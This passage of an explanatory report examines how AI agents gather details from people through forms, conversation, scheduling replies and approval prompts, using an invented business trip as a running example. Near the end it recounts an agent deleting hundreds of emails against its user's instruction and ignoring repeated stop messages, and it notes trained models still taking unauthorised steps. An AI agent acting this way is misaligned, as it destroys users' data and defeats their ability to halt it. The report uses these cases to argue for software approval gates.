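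Twenty-four people aged 18 to 31 each did three tasks with DuetUI and the same three with Stitch, a Google tool that generates interfaces from a conversation. DuetUI scored 73.7 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and Stitch scored 63.5. Participants spent 20 seconds on prompts with DuetUI and 49 with Stitch, but the tasks took about the same time (188 and 195 seconds), and the difference in overall workload was not statistically significant.

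They also went through more rounds with DuetUI, 6.9 on average compared with 2.4, and still preferred it, possibly because several quick clicks bother people less than one long message. This is another reason not to read too much into the drop from 3.4 rounds to 1.2 in the GenUI-Harness survey.

Stitch is a weak comparison for an agent because it designs mock-ups of applications and doesn't carry out tasks. One participant complained that it "just designs a program for you". DuetUI didn't make real bookings either, since a language model simulated the outside services. Some participants noticed information that looked false, and one said this had destroyed their trust in the system.

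The participants' comments support a fixed set of components. One praised DuetUI for producing much the same interface each time, and another said it would be unnerving to find a completely different one whenever they opened their phone. But when someone asked for a fully customised style, the component library couldn't provide it. In five cases, DuetUI produced no valid output even after three retries.

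Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, using models that are now old. Their system turned a question into a plan of screens and controls, wrote the code, and revised it up to five times against criteria a model wrote for that question. They recruited 428 people to compare the results with ordinary chat replies to 100 prompts. Most judges preferred the generated interface for 84% of the prompts when the chat replies came from Claude 3.7, which also wrote the interfaces, and for 69% when they came from GPT-4o.

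The advantage was much smaller when people brought their own questions. Across 380 questions from 76 people, the interface won 50.8% of the time and chat won 41.1%, with the rest tied. Claude 3.7 had written the 100 prompts for the first test, half of them as interactive tasks, which may have favoured interfaces. Preferences in that test also varied by subject, from 94% for the interface in data analysis to 50% in advanced machine learning. The repeated revisions could take several minutes, which is too long for someone who only wants to choose a flight.

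This study measured which reply people preferred, not whether an agent then did the right thing. The pages had no connection to outside systems, so they couldn't book anything. Among the comments about credibility, 86.5% favoured the generated interface, although many judges said both replies answered the question reasonably well. Chen and colleagues warn that a polished, tool-like page may make people trust its contents too much. If a neat page shows "Economy" in a locked field, Dana may assume the airline has a reason for it and press "Submit".

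## What forms miss and conversation captures

A form that works perfectly can still collect the wrong answer. Its author has to know the right questions and list options that cover the person's situation, and the person has to understand each question and already have an answer. Any of these conditions can fail on Dana's trip.

Suppose Dana had knee surgery in December and can't fully bend her left leg. The airline's special assistance menu offers a wheelchair, help with impaired sight, help with impaired hearing, or none. She picks "none" and gets a window seat. In conversation she would probably mention the knee, and the agent could look for a seat with the aisle on her left. It should also rule out the exit rows, which have more legroom but are only for passengers who can help in an evacuation. An "Other" box on the form would give her somewhere to mention the knee, but something would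 then have to read what she writes and work out what to do, and if a language model does that, the box is in effect a small conversation inside the form.

A car-hire form has a field labelled "Licence issue date". Dana has driven for sixteen years, but she renewed her licence last spring and enters the date on the new card. The software treats her as a new driver and adds a surcharge. In a conversation, she could ask which date the company means. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, reports that they can repeat or clarify a question on request. This helps only people who notice they are unsure. Once the company knows about the misreading, a line of help text under the field would work just as well.

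The last problem is harder to fix with help text. The airline offers Basic, Standard and Flexible fares, and Dana, who has never had to change a flight, takes the cheapest. She doesn't know that Basic won't let her move to a later flight if the meeting overruns, so the form has recorded a preference she never really had.

A good form still performs well against conversation. *Adaptive Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Field Recovery* (2026) compares three ways to choose questions for a first psychiatric appointment from a bank of 655. In 300 interviews with simulated patients, a standard clinical form recovered far more of the target information than random questions did. A language model that chose each question based on earlier answers recovered the most. But the test covered only four patients, each with five styles of behaviour, and clinicians had written all the questions.

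### Helping people work out what they want

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that most agents wrongly treat the user as an expert who can state any preference when asked. They borrow a distinction from economics between three kinds of product feature, each of which calls for something different from the agent:

- A search feature, such as the price, is one that the person can judge at once, so a question is enough.
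- An experience feature is one that people judge by looking at real options. Dana may not know whether she would accept a stopover to save $80 until she sees the two itineraries.
- A credence feature, such as the rules for changing a fare, needs an explanation first.

To check that people behave this way, the researchers asked 25 participants to imagine buying a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. Participants then stated a preference 85% of the time after requesting examples and 75% of the time after requesting an explanation. People needed help with different features, so a form's designer couldn't have known where to put the explanations. However, the researchers counted any written preference as a success and never repeated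 a question without giving help, so some participants might have come up with an answer anyway.

The researchers then built a test called CoShop, with 300 simulated shoppers based on records of clothes, films and books that people had bought or rated. Each shopper has a target item but at first knows only a few of its features, about 4 out of 37 for clothes. The agent has up to five turns to ask questions, show items or explain things. A shopper becomes aware of a feature only if the agent uses a method that suits it. The agent then recommends five items, and the shopper picks one using the features it now knows about.

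Claude Sonnet 4.6 led shoppers to the target 94% of the time when it had their full preferences from the start. Its score fell to 51% when it had to ask for them but shoppers could answer any question, and to 28% when some features needed examples or explanations. None of the five models, all now outdated, scored above 56% in any product category. They asked many questions, but the median number of explanations was zero for every model. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. GPT-4.1 mini's score rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers replaced its descriptions of example items with complete ones.

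The fall from 51% to 28% illustrates the theory more than it tests it, because the rules for the simulated shoppers make it impossible to succeed by asking questions alone. Some of the rules are also odd. The author's name counts as a credence feature for all 100 book buyers, although nobody needs a technical explanation to want another book by a favourite writer.

In one variant of the test, the agents had to label each question, example and explanation with the exact name of a column in the product catalogue. GPT-4.1 mini's score dropped from 36% to 6%, and gpt-oss-120b's from 19% to 1%. The models tended to invent names, such as "color" for a column called "perceived_colour_master_name". Saracay and colleagues say that larger models coped better, but they give figures only for these two. The shoppers never saw a form, so the test didn't measure how well people answer one, but it does show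 that an agent can hold a sensible conversation and still fail to connect it to the right fields. Software that made the agent choose from a list of valid names would prevent it from inventing them.

Forms can include examples and explanations too. An airline could put its three fares side by side and state under each what happens if a meeting overruns. But a form that explained all 37 features of a sweater would be unreadable. In a conversation, the agent can find out which explanations Dana needs.

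### Chatbots against questionnaires

Survey researchers have compared forms with chatbots since before modern language models. In *Comparing Data from Chatbot and Web Surveys*, Kim, Lee and Gweon (2019) gave 117 Korean adolescents the same rating questions through either a web page or a chatbot on Facebook Messenger. The chatbot took 27 minutes on average and the web page took 17 and a half. About 10% of chatbot respondents and 9% of web respondents dropped out. Bored respondents often give every item the same rating, so the researchers measured how much the answers varied, on a scale from 0 to 1. A chatbot that used casual language and emojis scored 0.62, but a formal chatbot scored 0.52 and the two web versions scored 0.50 and 0.53, so the chat format alone did not make answers more varied.

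Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, found a larger benefit with open questions. They asked about 600 video game players for their reactions to two trailers, using either a chatbot or an ordinary web survey. People invited to the chatbot were less likely to open it (85% compared with 91%), but 54% of those who opened it and qualified finished, compared with 24% for the web survey. Chatbot users' answers scored 25.7% higher on an index of relevance, clarity and detail. They took 24 minutes to finish, compared with 18 for the web survey. The chatbot could press people for more when an answer was short, which the web survey couldn't do. Four of the seven authors worked for the company that made the chatbot.

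A later experiment, *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026), isolates the effect of those follow-up questions. It surveyed 1,800 people through the same chat interface, randomly assigning them to plain questions or to versions in which a language model responded to their answers. When the model asked for more detail, people gave more specific answers to opinion questions and explained them better, but the survey took six minutes instead of three. The first follow-up made people 2 or 3 percentage points more likely to quit, and later ones had no detectable effect on quitting. Barari and colleagues also cite 1997 work by Schober and Conrad that found people misunderstood survey questions less often when they and the interviewer could both ask follow-ups. An exchange like that could have clarified Dana's licence date.

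More recent studies also find that AI interviewers get people to say more. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) presents an AI interview platform built for researchers, and LSE (2025) reports that interviews on it drew 142% more words than open text boxes. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), people spoke to an AI interviewer for nearly twice as long as they did when answering a fixed list of questions. With the AI interviewer, they covered more themes in three of the four parts, and they enjoyed both formats about equally. They spoke for even longer with human interviewers.

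Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated an AI interview as more engaging than the standard survey that followed it, yet many said they would prefer the standard survey next time. This preference was strongest among those who had typed their answers. Those who had chosen to speak strongly preferred the AI interview, perhaps because they already liked talking.

All these studies collected opinions and experiences, where more detail is the goal. An agent that needs to know how many bags Dana is checking gains nothing from a longer answer. The results support conversation for open questions, such as what the trip is for and what could go wrong. Even for these questions, extra detail can harm the person who gives it. When researchers designed chatbots to extract personal information, over 90% of participants in two versions volunteered details that a comparison form didn't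 ask for. Only three people using the form did so (*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025)).

### Required fields before the idea is ready

Forms also require answers at a particular moment. *Rethinking the UI of GenUI* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares two tools that produce mock-ups of apps. In its introductory walkthrough, Larry, an invented product manager, wants an app for planning family weekends. In Google's Stitch, he types one sentence and gets a design. In MindSpan, the researchers' own prototype, he must first fill in four fields (context, user, goal and tasks) and has to stop and think about what the parents are trying to achieve.

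Larry's story is an illustration, but the paper also reports an experiment in which 24 professionals used both tools for 20 minutes each. Their ratings of the two input methods did not differ significantly. In interviews, 19 preferred to start with free text, and ten described difficulty with the form or said they weren't ready for it. One described having ideas that "don't fit any of those boxes". Participants whose activity the researchers could log spent an average of 5.9 minutes of an 18-minute session on the form.

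Several participants valued the effort the form required. One had not distinguished tasks from goals until the form required it. People also tended to fill in each field once, whereas they rewrote their free-text prompts repeatedly. The tools also differed in how they explored and displayed designs, which could have affected opinions of the input methods. Still, the interviews suggest that the same question can be a nuisance at the start of a task and useful ten minutes later.

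### Defaults and the order of options

A form also influences the answers it collects. If "Economy" is already selected, Dana may keep it because changing it takes effort, because she reads it as a recommendation, or because she never notices the field. Order matters too. Someone reading a list of flights may stop at the first acceptable one, while someone hearing the list over the phone may remember the last one best. Survey designers can shuffle the options so that these effects average out over thousands of people, but shuffling doesn't help Dana book one flight. The agent should list her flights in an order with an obvious meaning, such as departure time.

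Barari and colleagues measured something close to people's tendency to accept a default. In one version of their survey, respondents answered in their own words, then confirmed or rejected a category the chatbot proposed for the answer. Across five questions, respondents confirmed 92% to 96% of the proposed categories, while human coders who read samples of the same answers agreed with only 61% to 91%. Respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, but the coders thought it was right for 10% to 40% of answers.

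Some of this gap could arise because people know what they meant better than a coder does. But people rarely chose "none of the above", which suggests that many accepted a category that was only close to what they meant. This did limited harm to the survey, since the overall mix of answers stayed similar to that in the other versions. It could do more harm in a booking, because a fare that is only close to what Dana wanted may be one she can't change.

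### When the person can't use a visual form

Blind people can fill in a well-labelled form with a screen reader, so they don't necessarily need a conversation. Speech can be easier for someone whose hands shake or who reads with difficulty, and it is the only safe option for Dana while she is driving the hire car. It also works for people who have only a telephone. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* describes an AI voice interviewer that conducted a 123-question survey with multiple-choice questions, rating scales and questions that depended on earlier answers.

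An agent that collects information by phone still has to record it as named values. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes a system for calls with patients in which speech recognition transcribes the call and a language model uses the transcript to fill in a template. Each field must contain either a value of the right type or a symbol that means "not filled". This rule means the model doesn't have to invent an answer, but it doesn't catch a misheard value of the right type, such as "fifty" for "fifteen".

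A voice agent should read back names, dates and amounts, and offer to send them as a text message. Callers can't glance back over a list, so the agent should offer three flights at a time instead of fifteen. Voice excludes people too, including many who are deaf or have a speech impairment, so a service that adds voice should keep the form.

### Talk first, then correct the values

Many of the designers who tried MindSpan and Stitch suggested a compromise, in which people start with free text and the tool gradually sorts it into fields. Chen and colleagues recommend exploring this but did not test it. For Dana, it could begin with a message such as "I need to be at the client's by eleven, the meeting may overrun, and I can't bend my left knee." The agent would explain what the fares allow, then show her this:

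| Detail | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At the client's office by | 11:00, Chicago time | Dana's message |
| Seat | Aisle on her left | Inferred from her knee |
| Return ticket | Changeable | Inferred from the meeting |
| Checked bags | Blank | Not mentioned |

She can overwrite any line. A short list helps the agent too. In *Evaluating the Challenges of LLMs in Real-world Medical Follow-up* (2025), chatbots extracted answers less accurately as forms grew longer, unless a more structured process guided them.

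Recording that an answer is unknown matters as much as recording the answers themselves. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), clinicians interviewed simulated patients, then recorded what they had learned and marked half of the fields as unclear or not addressed. A language model used those labels much less often and was more likely to commit to an answer. An agent that did the same would enter "0" for Dana's bags, and she might not notice.

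People also want to see what an agent has recorded. In *Conversational AI for Automated Patient Questionnaire Completion* (2026), eight people, six of them patients, saw a demonstration of a chatbot that asks about back pain, and the group said each patient should have access to everything the chatbot had gathered. *Bridging UI Design and chatbot Interactions* (2025) proposes adding two more features of forms to chat, explicit "submit" and "reset" actions. With a submit step, saying "that's fine" while discussing seats wouldn't send the whole booking.

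The survey respondents accepted nearly every category the chatbot proposed, and with this design Dana may accept the agent's list just as readily. She has to answer a blank field but can skip one the agent has already filled in. For the return ticket, the agent could leave the choice open and show her two fares, listing under each what she would pay to take a later flight.

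## Scheduling, and answers that arrive late

Dana can choose her own fare and seat, but the time of her one-hour meeting in Chicago also depends on five other people. Suppose Priya, Tom, Luis and Mei work in the client's Chicago office, and Grace will join by video from London. Dana can be at the office from 11:00 on Tuesday and has to leave at 16:00 to return the car, so there are five possible hours for the meeting.

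The agent emails all five. Priya can do any time except one o'clock. Tom is free from one and might be able to move his eleven o'clock. Luis writes "free until 3", Mei writes "not lunchtime", and Grace writes "I can do 5, or 6 at a push".

The agent can't compare these replies until it has put them in the same terms. Grace means London time, so her five o'clock is 11:00 in Chicago. Luis can make a one-hour meeting that starts at two, but not one that starts at half past. Priya's one o'clock is a firm constraint, while Tom's "might" and Grace's "at a push" are soft ones, which people can bend at some cost. In Chicago time, the replies make this grid:

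| Start | Priya | Tom | Luis | Mei | Grace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | Free | Maybe | Free | Free | Free |
| 12:00 | Free | Busy | Free | Busy | Maybe |
| 13:00 | Busy | Free | Free | Unclear | Busy |
| 14:00 | Free | Free | Free | Free | Busy |
| 15:00 | Free | Free | Busy | Free | Busy |

Only Tom has a conflict at 11:00, so the agent should ask him whether he can move his appointment and leave the other four alone. It doesn't need to find out whether Mei's lunchtime includes one o'clock, because Priya is busy then. If Tom can't move, the agent should ask Dana whether the meeting can go ahead at 14:00 without Grace, or whether she could travel on another day. It should settle this before buying a nonrefundable ticket for Tuesday.

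### Does a grid beat an email thread?

The evidence is less favourable to grids than this example suggests. In *Togedule*, Song, Ashktorab and Malone (2025) had 18 people choose meeting times for groups of six or ten, using written messages, a shared calendar that shaded each slot by the number of people free, or the researchers' own tool, Togedule. Outside raters scored the choices, and the researchers counted those scoring above average as good. Of the choices made from messages, 61% were good, compared with 22% from the shaded calendar and 72% from Togedule. Togedule's lead over the calendar was statistically significant, but its lead over messages was not.

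A shaded calendar shows how many people are free, but the organiser also needs to know who can't attend and how definite that is. Togedule records "maybe" separately from "free" and lets the organiser mark each person as required or optional. Organisers found using it much less mentally demanding than reading messages, but their choices were not clearly better.

For the 48 people who only had to give their availability, all three methods took about four minutes. In an earlier trial with ten people, some of those given a full grid left out times that might have worked, because there were too many to go through. Togedule therefore shortens the list as replies come in, so that later respondents see mainly the times that suit the earlier ones. This can cause problems if the most popular time becomes unavailable, because nobody has asked the later respondents about the others. Respondents can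 press a button to see the full list.

### How often five people share a free hour

Suppose each of the five is free in a given hour with probability one half, independently of the others. The chance that all five are free is (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32. Over n independent hours, the chance of at least one hour when all five are free is 1 − (31/32)^n. The table gives this chance for Tuesday's five hours and for ten hours over two days, and shows how it changes if Dana needs fewer people.

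| Who has to attend | Chance in one hour | Five hours | Ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 in 32 | 15% | 27% |
| Everyone except Grace | 1 in 16 | 28% | 48% |
| Any four or more | 6 in 32 | 65% | 87% |

If everyone must attend, the agent needs 22 possible hours to have a better than 50% chance of finding one that works. If it proposed one hour at a time, it would need 32 proposals on average and would have to consult five people about each. It should therefore ask everyone about all the hours at once. It should also ask Dana early which people are essential, since her answer can help more than adding a second day of possible times.

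In practice, people's free hours are not independent. Colleagues in one office share team meetings and lunch hours, so they tend to be free at the same times, which improves the odds of finding a slot. Someone who is travelling is unavailable all day, so adding a second day helps more than adding hours to the first.

Replies also become outdated. Suppose five people offer 11:00, and each has an independent 5% chance per day of filling it with something else. After three days, the probability that all five are still free is 0.95^15, or about 46%.

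A temporary hold, which is a tentative calendar entry that blocks other bookings until a set time, reduces this risk. While the agent waits for Tom, it could hold 11:00 and 14:00 in Dana's calendar and in any others it has permission to change. Once he replies, the agent turns one hold into the meeting and deletes the other. The calendar software has to check that an hour is free and place the hold in a single operation. Otherwise two agents could both find 11:00 free and book it.

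Every hold should expire. Without an expiry time, one agent could hold an hour of Priya's time while waiting for Tom, another could hold the same hour of Tom's while waiting for Priya, and neither could book its meeting. Holding ten possible hours in six calendars would also block sixty hours of people's time, so the agent should narrow the choice to one or two before holding anything.

### Calendar.help and the people behind it

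*Calendar.help* (Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, 2017) describes an email scheduling assistant that Microsoft researchers built before software could reliably read invitees' replies. A user copied the assistant, Cal, into an email, and Cal sent the invitees a list of times. Software handled the steps it could, and workers without special training did small, separate tasks, such as reading which times an invitee had accepted. If a request didn't fit the standard procedure, a scheduling expert took it over.

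In a trial from April to August 2016, 178 employees of a large technology company made 1,894 requests, and 1,626 of them led to a meeting. Organisers cancelled the rest. The system completed 39% of requests without an expert, and these took an average of 2.6 minutes of workers' time, compared with 19.3 minutes for the others.

The most common reason for calling in an expert was that an invitee had sent several replies or an unexpected one (32%). In 27% of cases no proposed time suited everyone, and in 26% an invitee hadn't answered in time. Some requests had more than one of these problems. The trial is a weak guide to a meeting like Dana's, because 84% of the requests were for two people. Cranshaw and colleagues found larger groups harder to schedule, and suggested that a shared poll might suit them better.

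They also used the workers' answers to train a simple program to read replies. In an offline test, it judged 88% of individual times correctly but got every time right in only 73% of replies, because small errors add up, as they do across the details of a car hire.

### Language models on the same job

A current language model can easily interpret "6 at a push", but agents have done badly when they also had to negotiate in conversation. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five agents a private calendar and asked them to find a 20-minute gap they all shared. Each puzzle had two to five solutions, and the agents were not allowed to reveal their whole calendars. The table shows the percentage of 200 puzzles they solved when they talked freely, when they also kept a structured record of availability and rejected times, and when they kept that record and followed fixed stages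 of searching, proposing and voting.

| Model | Free conversation | With a record | With a record and stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1 | 2 | 42 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 17 | 36.5 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 22.5 | 38 | 63 |
| Qwen-Plus | 13.5 | 40 | 63.5 |

These are small or older models, but stronger ones can fail in similar ways. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a professor's agent had to arrange a meeting with the agents of up to seven teaching assistants. In one version, Claude Opus 4.8 acted for the professor and GPT-5.4 for everyone else. When the professor's agent kept a separate context for each conversation, it couldn't combine the replies, and all ten attempts with seven assistants failed. Some agents exchanged messages endlessly without agreeing, and others gave different assistants different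 times. When the professor's agent could see all its conversations together, nine of the ten attempts succeeded.

Agents also had trouble ending conversations. When GPT-5.4 acted for both sides in arranging a meeting between the professor and one student, the two agents sent 162 messages on average, largely because they kept acknowledging each other after booking it. In another test, Chugh and colleagues planted an agent that kept making excuses, which often delayed the group meeting beyond the requested week because nobody had specified how many people were enough or who could postpone it. Dana's agent could avoid that problem by asking her who is essential before it writes to anyone.

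*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' conversations with a much simpler scheduling method. It tested seven models as assistants to five people, three of whom had to attend each meeting. The models placed between 77% and 93% of their meetings and needed three to four messages for each. The simpler method was a fixed procedure without a language model. Each invitee's program sent the organiser's program a number for every hour, showing how inconvenient it would be to free that hour, and the organiser's program picked the hour with the lowest total. This procedure placed every meeting, using two messages for each.

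The fixed procedure has the drawback of revealing something about every hour in each person's calendar. Zou and colleagues also tried two procedures that disclosed almost nothing, but these placed only 46% to 63% of meetings. Saying too little can also divide the disruption unfairly. GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own difficulties and constraints less often than the other models (6% compared with 29%), and when some appointments were more disruptive to move than others, it produced the most uneven split. Grace's agent should be able to say that six o'clock is difficult without disclosing that she has a medical appointment.

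A single agent that writes to everyone avoids negotiations between agents, but it can still act too soon. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), agents serving several users sometimes failed to notice that someone's availability was missing, or settled on a time prematurely.

These results favour using a model to turn people's replies into rows of a grid, and ordinary code to compare the rows. The grid should be stored outside the conversation, like the details of a car hire.

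### Reaching someone who is not in the chat

Tom has no chat open with Dana's agent, and Dana may be giving a presentation when the agent needs her. *Human in the Loop Agent*, a page from AGNTCY, a project that builds infrastructure for agents, splits this problem in two. The software has to pause the task and resume it later, and it has to reach the person by email, a messaging service or some other route.

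Twilio, a company that sells messaging and voice services, proposed a standard way to reach people in February 2026. Twilio's *Introducing A2H* (2026) defines five types of request that an agent can make to the person it serves:

| Type | Purpose | Example from Dana's trip |
|---|---|---|
| INFORM | Give notice, with no reply expected | The 8:10 is running late |
| COLLECT | Obtain structured data | Her driving licence number |
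| AUTHORIZE | Obtain approval, with proof of who gave it | Buying the flight |
| ESCALATE | Pass her to human support | A dispute over the hire car |
| RESULT | Report how a task ended | The meeting is booked |

The agent sends its request to a gateway, a program that chooses a channel such as text message, email or WhatsApp, delivers the request, and tries another channel if the first fails. In Twilio's example, someone gets a text message asking them to approve a $450 flight, and the request expires after 300 seconds. The text says to reply "YES", but the request also requires a passkey, a cryptographic sign-in on the person's device, so a bare "YES" shouldn't be enough.

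A five-minute expiry may suit a fare that could change, but Tom would miss the question if he were in a two-hour workshop. The agent should base the expiry on how long the offer will last and how soon it needs the answer. If the offer lasts only a few minutes and the person will probably be away longer, the agent should wait until they are back and then search again.

A2H is a proposal from a single vendor, Twilio, which released it with a demonstration gateway. Twilio left several features for later versions, including standing approvals, withdrawal of an approval, delegation, and approval by several people. A different proposal with the same name, *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), also proposes a standard way for agents to find and contact people across messaging platforms.

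### A pause from start to finish

A gateway can deliver the question to Tom, but the agent still has to manage the wait. With the times in Chicago time, it could go like this:

1. On Wednesday 6 January at 10:00, the agent saves the grid, the question for Tom, the deadline, and what to do after each possible outcome. It does this before sending anything, so that even an immediate reply will find a record.
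2. It places the holds and asks Tom whether he can meet from 11:00 to 12:00 on Tuesday 12 January, with a reply needed by 17:00 on Thursday. The agent can then stop running.
3. On Thursday at 10:00, a timer triggers one reminder.
4. If Tom hasn't replied by 17:00, the question expires. The agent releases the 11:00 hold and asks Dana about meeting at 14:00 without Grace.
5. If he does reply in time, the software loads the saved record and matches his answer to the question.
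6. Before booking, the agent checks that the other four can still make 11:00 and that Dana's travel plans haven't changed. It then sends the invitations.

MCP's request state preserves information in a similar way for a single tool call. Calendar.help had to preserve it for whole requests, which typically took days. It stored each request while it waited and reloaded it when something happened. The developers kept changing the procedure while requests were pending, so the system finished each request under the version it had started with. Otherwise, an update on Thursday could leave the agent unable to use a record saved on Wednesday.

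Cranshaw and colleagues estimated that the first automatic reminder brought in 15% to 22% more replies, but 14% of all requests never got a reply. They then designed a second reminder, which they expected to add 5% to 7%, and an automatic cancellation that would warn the organiser first. Neither was in use when they published. One job candidate complained that Cal was pushy, and the team limited follow-ups to business hours. For Grace, that should mean business hours in London.

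If the connection fails during the last step, the agent may not know whether the invitations went out. Sending them again could put two meetings in everyone's calendar, so it should first look for the original. *An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols* (Okutomi, 2026) proposes a general rule that a timeout alone doesn't count as failure, and that if the action may already have had an effect in the outside world, the software must find out what happened before it retries. The paper would also require fresh authorisation to resume an action that someone has paused.

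### Replies that come late, twice or corrected

Okutomi's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the body that develops internet standards. Okutomi wrote it alone as a basis for discussion and describes it as intentionally incomplete, and it expires in February 2027. But it covers people who answer twice, correct themselves or change their minds, which a simple exchange of one question and one answer does not. Unexpected replies were also the most common reason Calendar.help needed an expert.

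In the draft's scheme, each message becomes a permanent entry, and several responses can point to the same question. A correction or withdrawal points to the earlier entry that it replaces, which stays in the record. Tom's messages could produce these entries:

| Received | Tom's message | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 11:20 | "Should be OK" | Response, interim |
| Wednesday 15:05 | "Yes, 11 works" | Response, final |
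| Thursday 09:10 | "Sorry, I meant 11:30" | Correction of Wednesday's final response |
| Friday 08:30 | "I can't make it after all" | Withdrawal of Thursday's correction |

Software can follow these links to find out what still applies, without relying on a model to reread the thread. But if a model decides which message corrects which, it can link the wrong ones, and the draft reports no tests of how often this happens.

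"Final" means only that Tom regards his answer as final. If the agent made the booking for 11:00 on Wednesday afternoon, his correction on Thursday doesn't change it. Moving the meeting is a new action that needs its own authorisation, and the agent would have to consult Mei, whose lunch may start at twelve. The agent should treat a late "yes" the same way. It can record the reply and tell Dana that 11:00 may be possible again, but it shouldn't cancel a meeting that the others have already accepted for 14:00.

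The draft also records both who sent a reply and who is responsible for it. If Tom's assistant answers for him, both names go into the entry, and the software has to verify that the assistant may act for him.

### When somebody else can answer

Business software has for many years passed absent people's work to others. OASIS's *Web Services* (2010) defines WS-HumanTask, a specification for tasks that a program gives to people, such as approving a mortgage. A task can have several potential owners. When one claims it, the software reserves it for that person so that two people don't do the same work.

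Each task can have a deadline for starting and another for finishing. Missing a deadline doesn't change the task's state, but it can trigger a reminder or a reassignment. One of the specification's examples is an insurance claim that nobody has started on within three days. If the claim is for less than 10,000, the software reminds the potential owners, and also notifies the regional manager if the claim is urgent. If it is for 10,000 or more, the software reassigns it to a named person, Alan. Oracle's *Escalation, Expiration, and Delegation* describes a similar arrangement in which an unanswered task can expire and go to a manager.

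WS-HumanTask distinguishes delegating a task from forwarding it. Delegating makes another person the task's current owner, while forwarding removes the sender from the list of potential owners and puts the new person or people in their place. Okutomi's draft is stricter about delegation and keeps the person who delegates responsible while the other person does the work.

This would help if Dana's company had to approve her travel budget while the usual manager was on holiday, because the agent could send the request to a deputy the company had already authorised. But a manager can't say whether Tom is free at 11:00 unless Tom has shared his diary, and a deputy can't accept the car-hire agreement as Dana. In those cases, the agent has to wait for the right person or change the plan.

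## How an approval step holds an action until a person decides

Dana's agent now has everything it needs to buy her ticket for the 8:10 except her permission. An approval step makes the purchase wait for it:

1. The model writes a tool call, such as book_flight with its six arguments.
2. Software outside the model intercepts the call before it reaches the server.
3. A rule determines whether to run the call, block it or ask Dana.
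4. If the rule is to ask, Dana sees an approval prompt, a message asking her to allow or refuse this one action.
5. The call runs only if she allows it. The model then receives the result, or learns that she refused.

Only the software can send the call for a purchase that the model proposes. In *Laravel AI SDK Ships a Human-in-the-Loop API*, Van Johnson (2026) describes the approval step in a toolkit for web developers. A programmer marks a tool, such as one that issues refunds, as requiring approval. When the model calls that tool, the toolkit pauses the run and gives the application the pending call's identifier and arguments to show to a reviewer. Once the reviewer decides, the run continues from where it stopped.

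The rule in step 3 can be very simple. Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* describes three modes that users can choose for its coding agent: ask before every call, ask only before riskier ones such as file edits, or never ask. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that stops before creating, modifying, sending, posting or deleting anything in an outside system. Rules like these are predictable, but they treat deleting a draft the same as deleting an archive.

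A second model can make finer distinctions. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes how Amazon's coding tool Kiro applies the user's rules first, then has a model review any action they don't cover. The model approves the action, blocks it, or, in uncertain cases, prompts the user. Users see fewer prompts, but a dangerous action can get through if the model misclassifies it as routine.

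### Why "confirm before acting" is not an approval step

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her account. This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes as compressing a long session once the model's context is full. According to Yue, the compressed version left out her instruction.

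The agent began deleting emails. A screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed all the processes, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

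Yue's instruction was only text for the model to read, so it could work only while it stayed in the context and the model followed it. Nothing else prevented the model from deleting emails. If software had held each deletion for Yue's approval, compaction could not have removed the check, and the emails would have stayed in the inbox until she approved. Instead, she had to notice the problem and intervene in time. Her messages to stop also went to the model, whereas a dependable stop button has to act on the software that runs the model.

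Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had violated her instruction and wouldn't do it again. That promise is also just text, so another compaction could remove it.

Training a model to ask is more durable, because compaction can't erase training. OpenAI told Sherwood News that it had trained its earlier ChatGPT agent to request permission for tasks with real-world consequences (*OpenAI's new agent is here to help you buy tuxedos*). But training only makes asking more likely. Microsoft trained its Fara-1.5 models to stop before unauthorised steps, and they still took some.

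Even an approval step that intercepts actions can stop only those that pass through it. Yue's agent typed commands into a terminal, so a check on a separate "delete email" tool wouldn't have stopped it. DevToCash's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval Gates for DevOps AI Agents* (2026), a guide for engineers who maintain online services, therefore adds a second limit. The program that carries out approved changes can perform only the operations on a fixed list, whatever the agent proposes or the person approves.

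### What the prompt should show

A prompt for Dana's flight could contain the following:

| Item | What Dana sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Buy one plane ticket |
| Flight | Boston to Chicago, Tuesday 12 January 2027, 8:10 |
| First name on ticket | Dana |
| Total | $450, to the company card |
| What happens next | The travel company charges the card immediately |
| Can she undo it? | No, the fare is nonrefundable |

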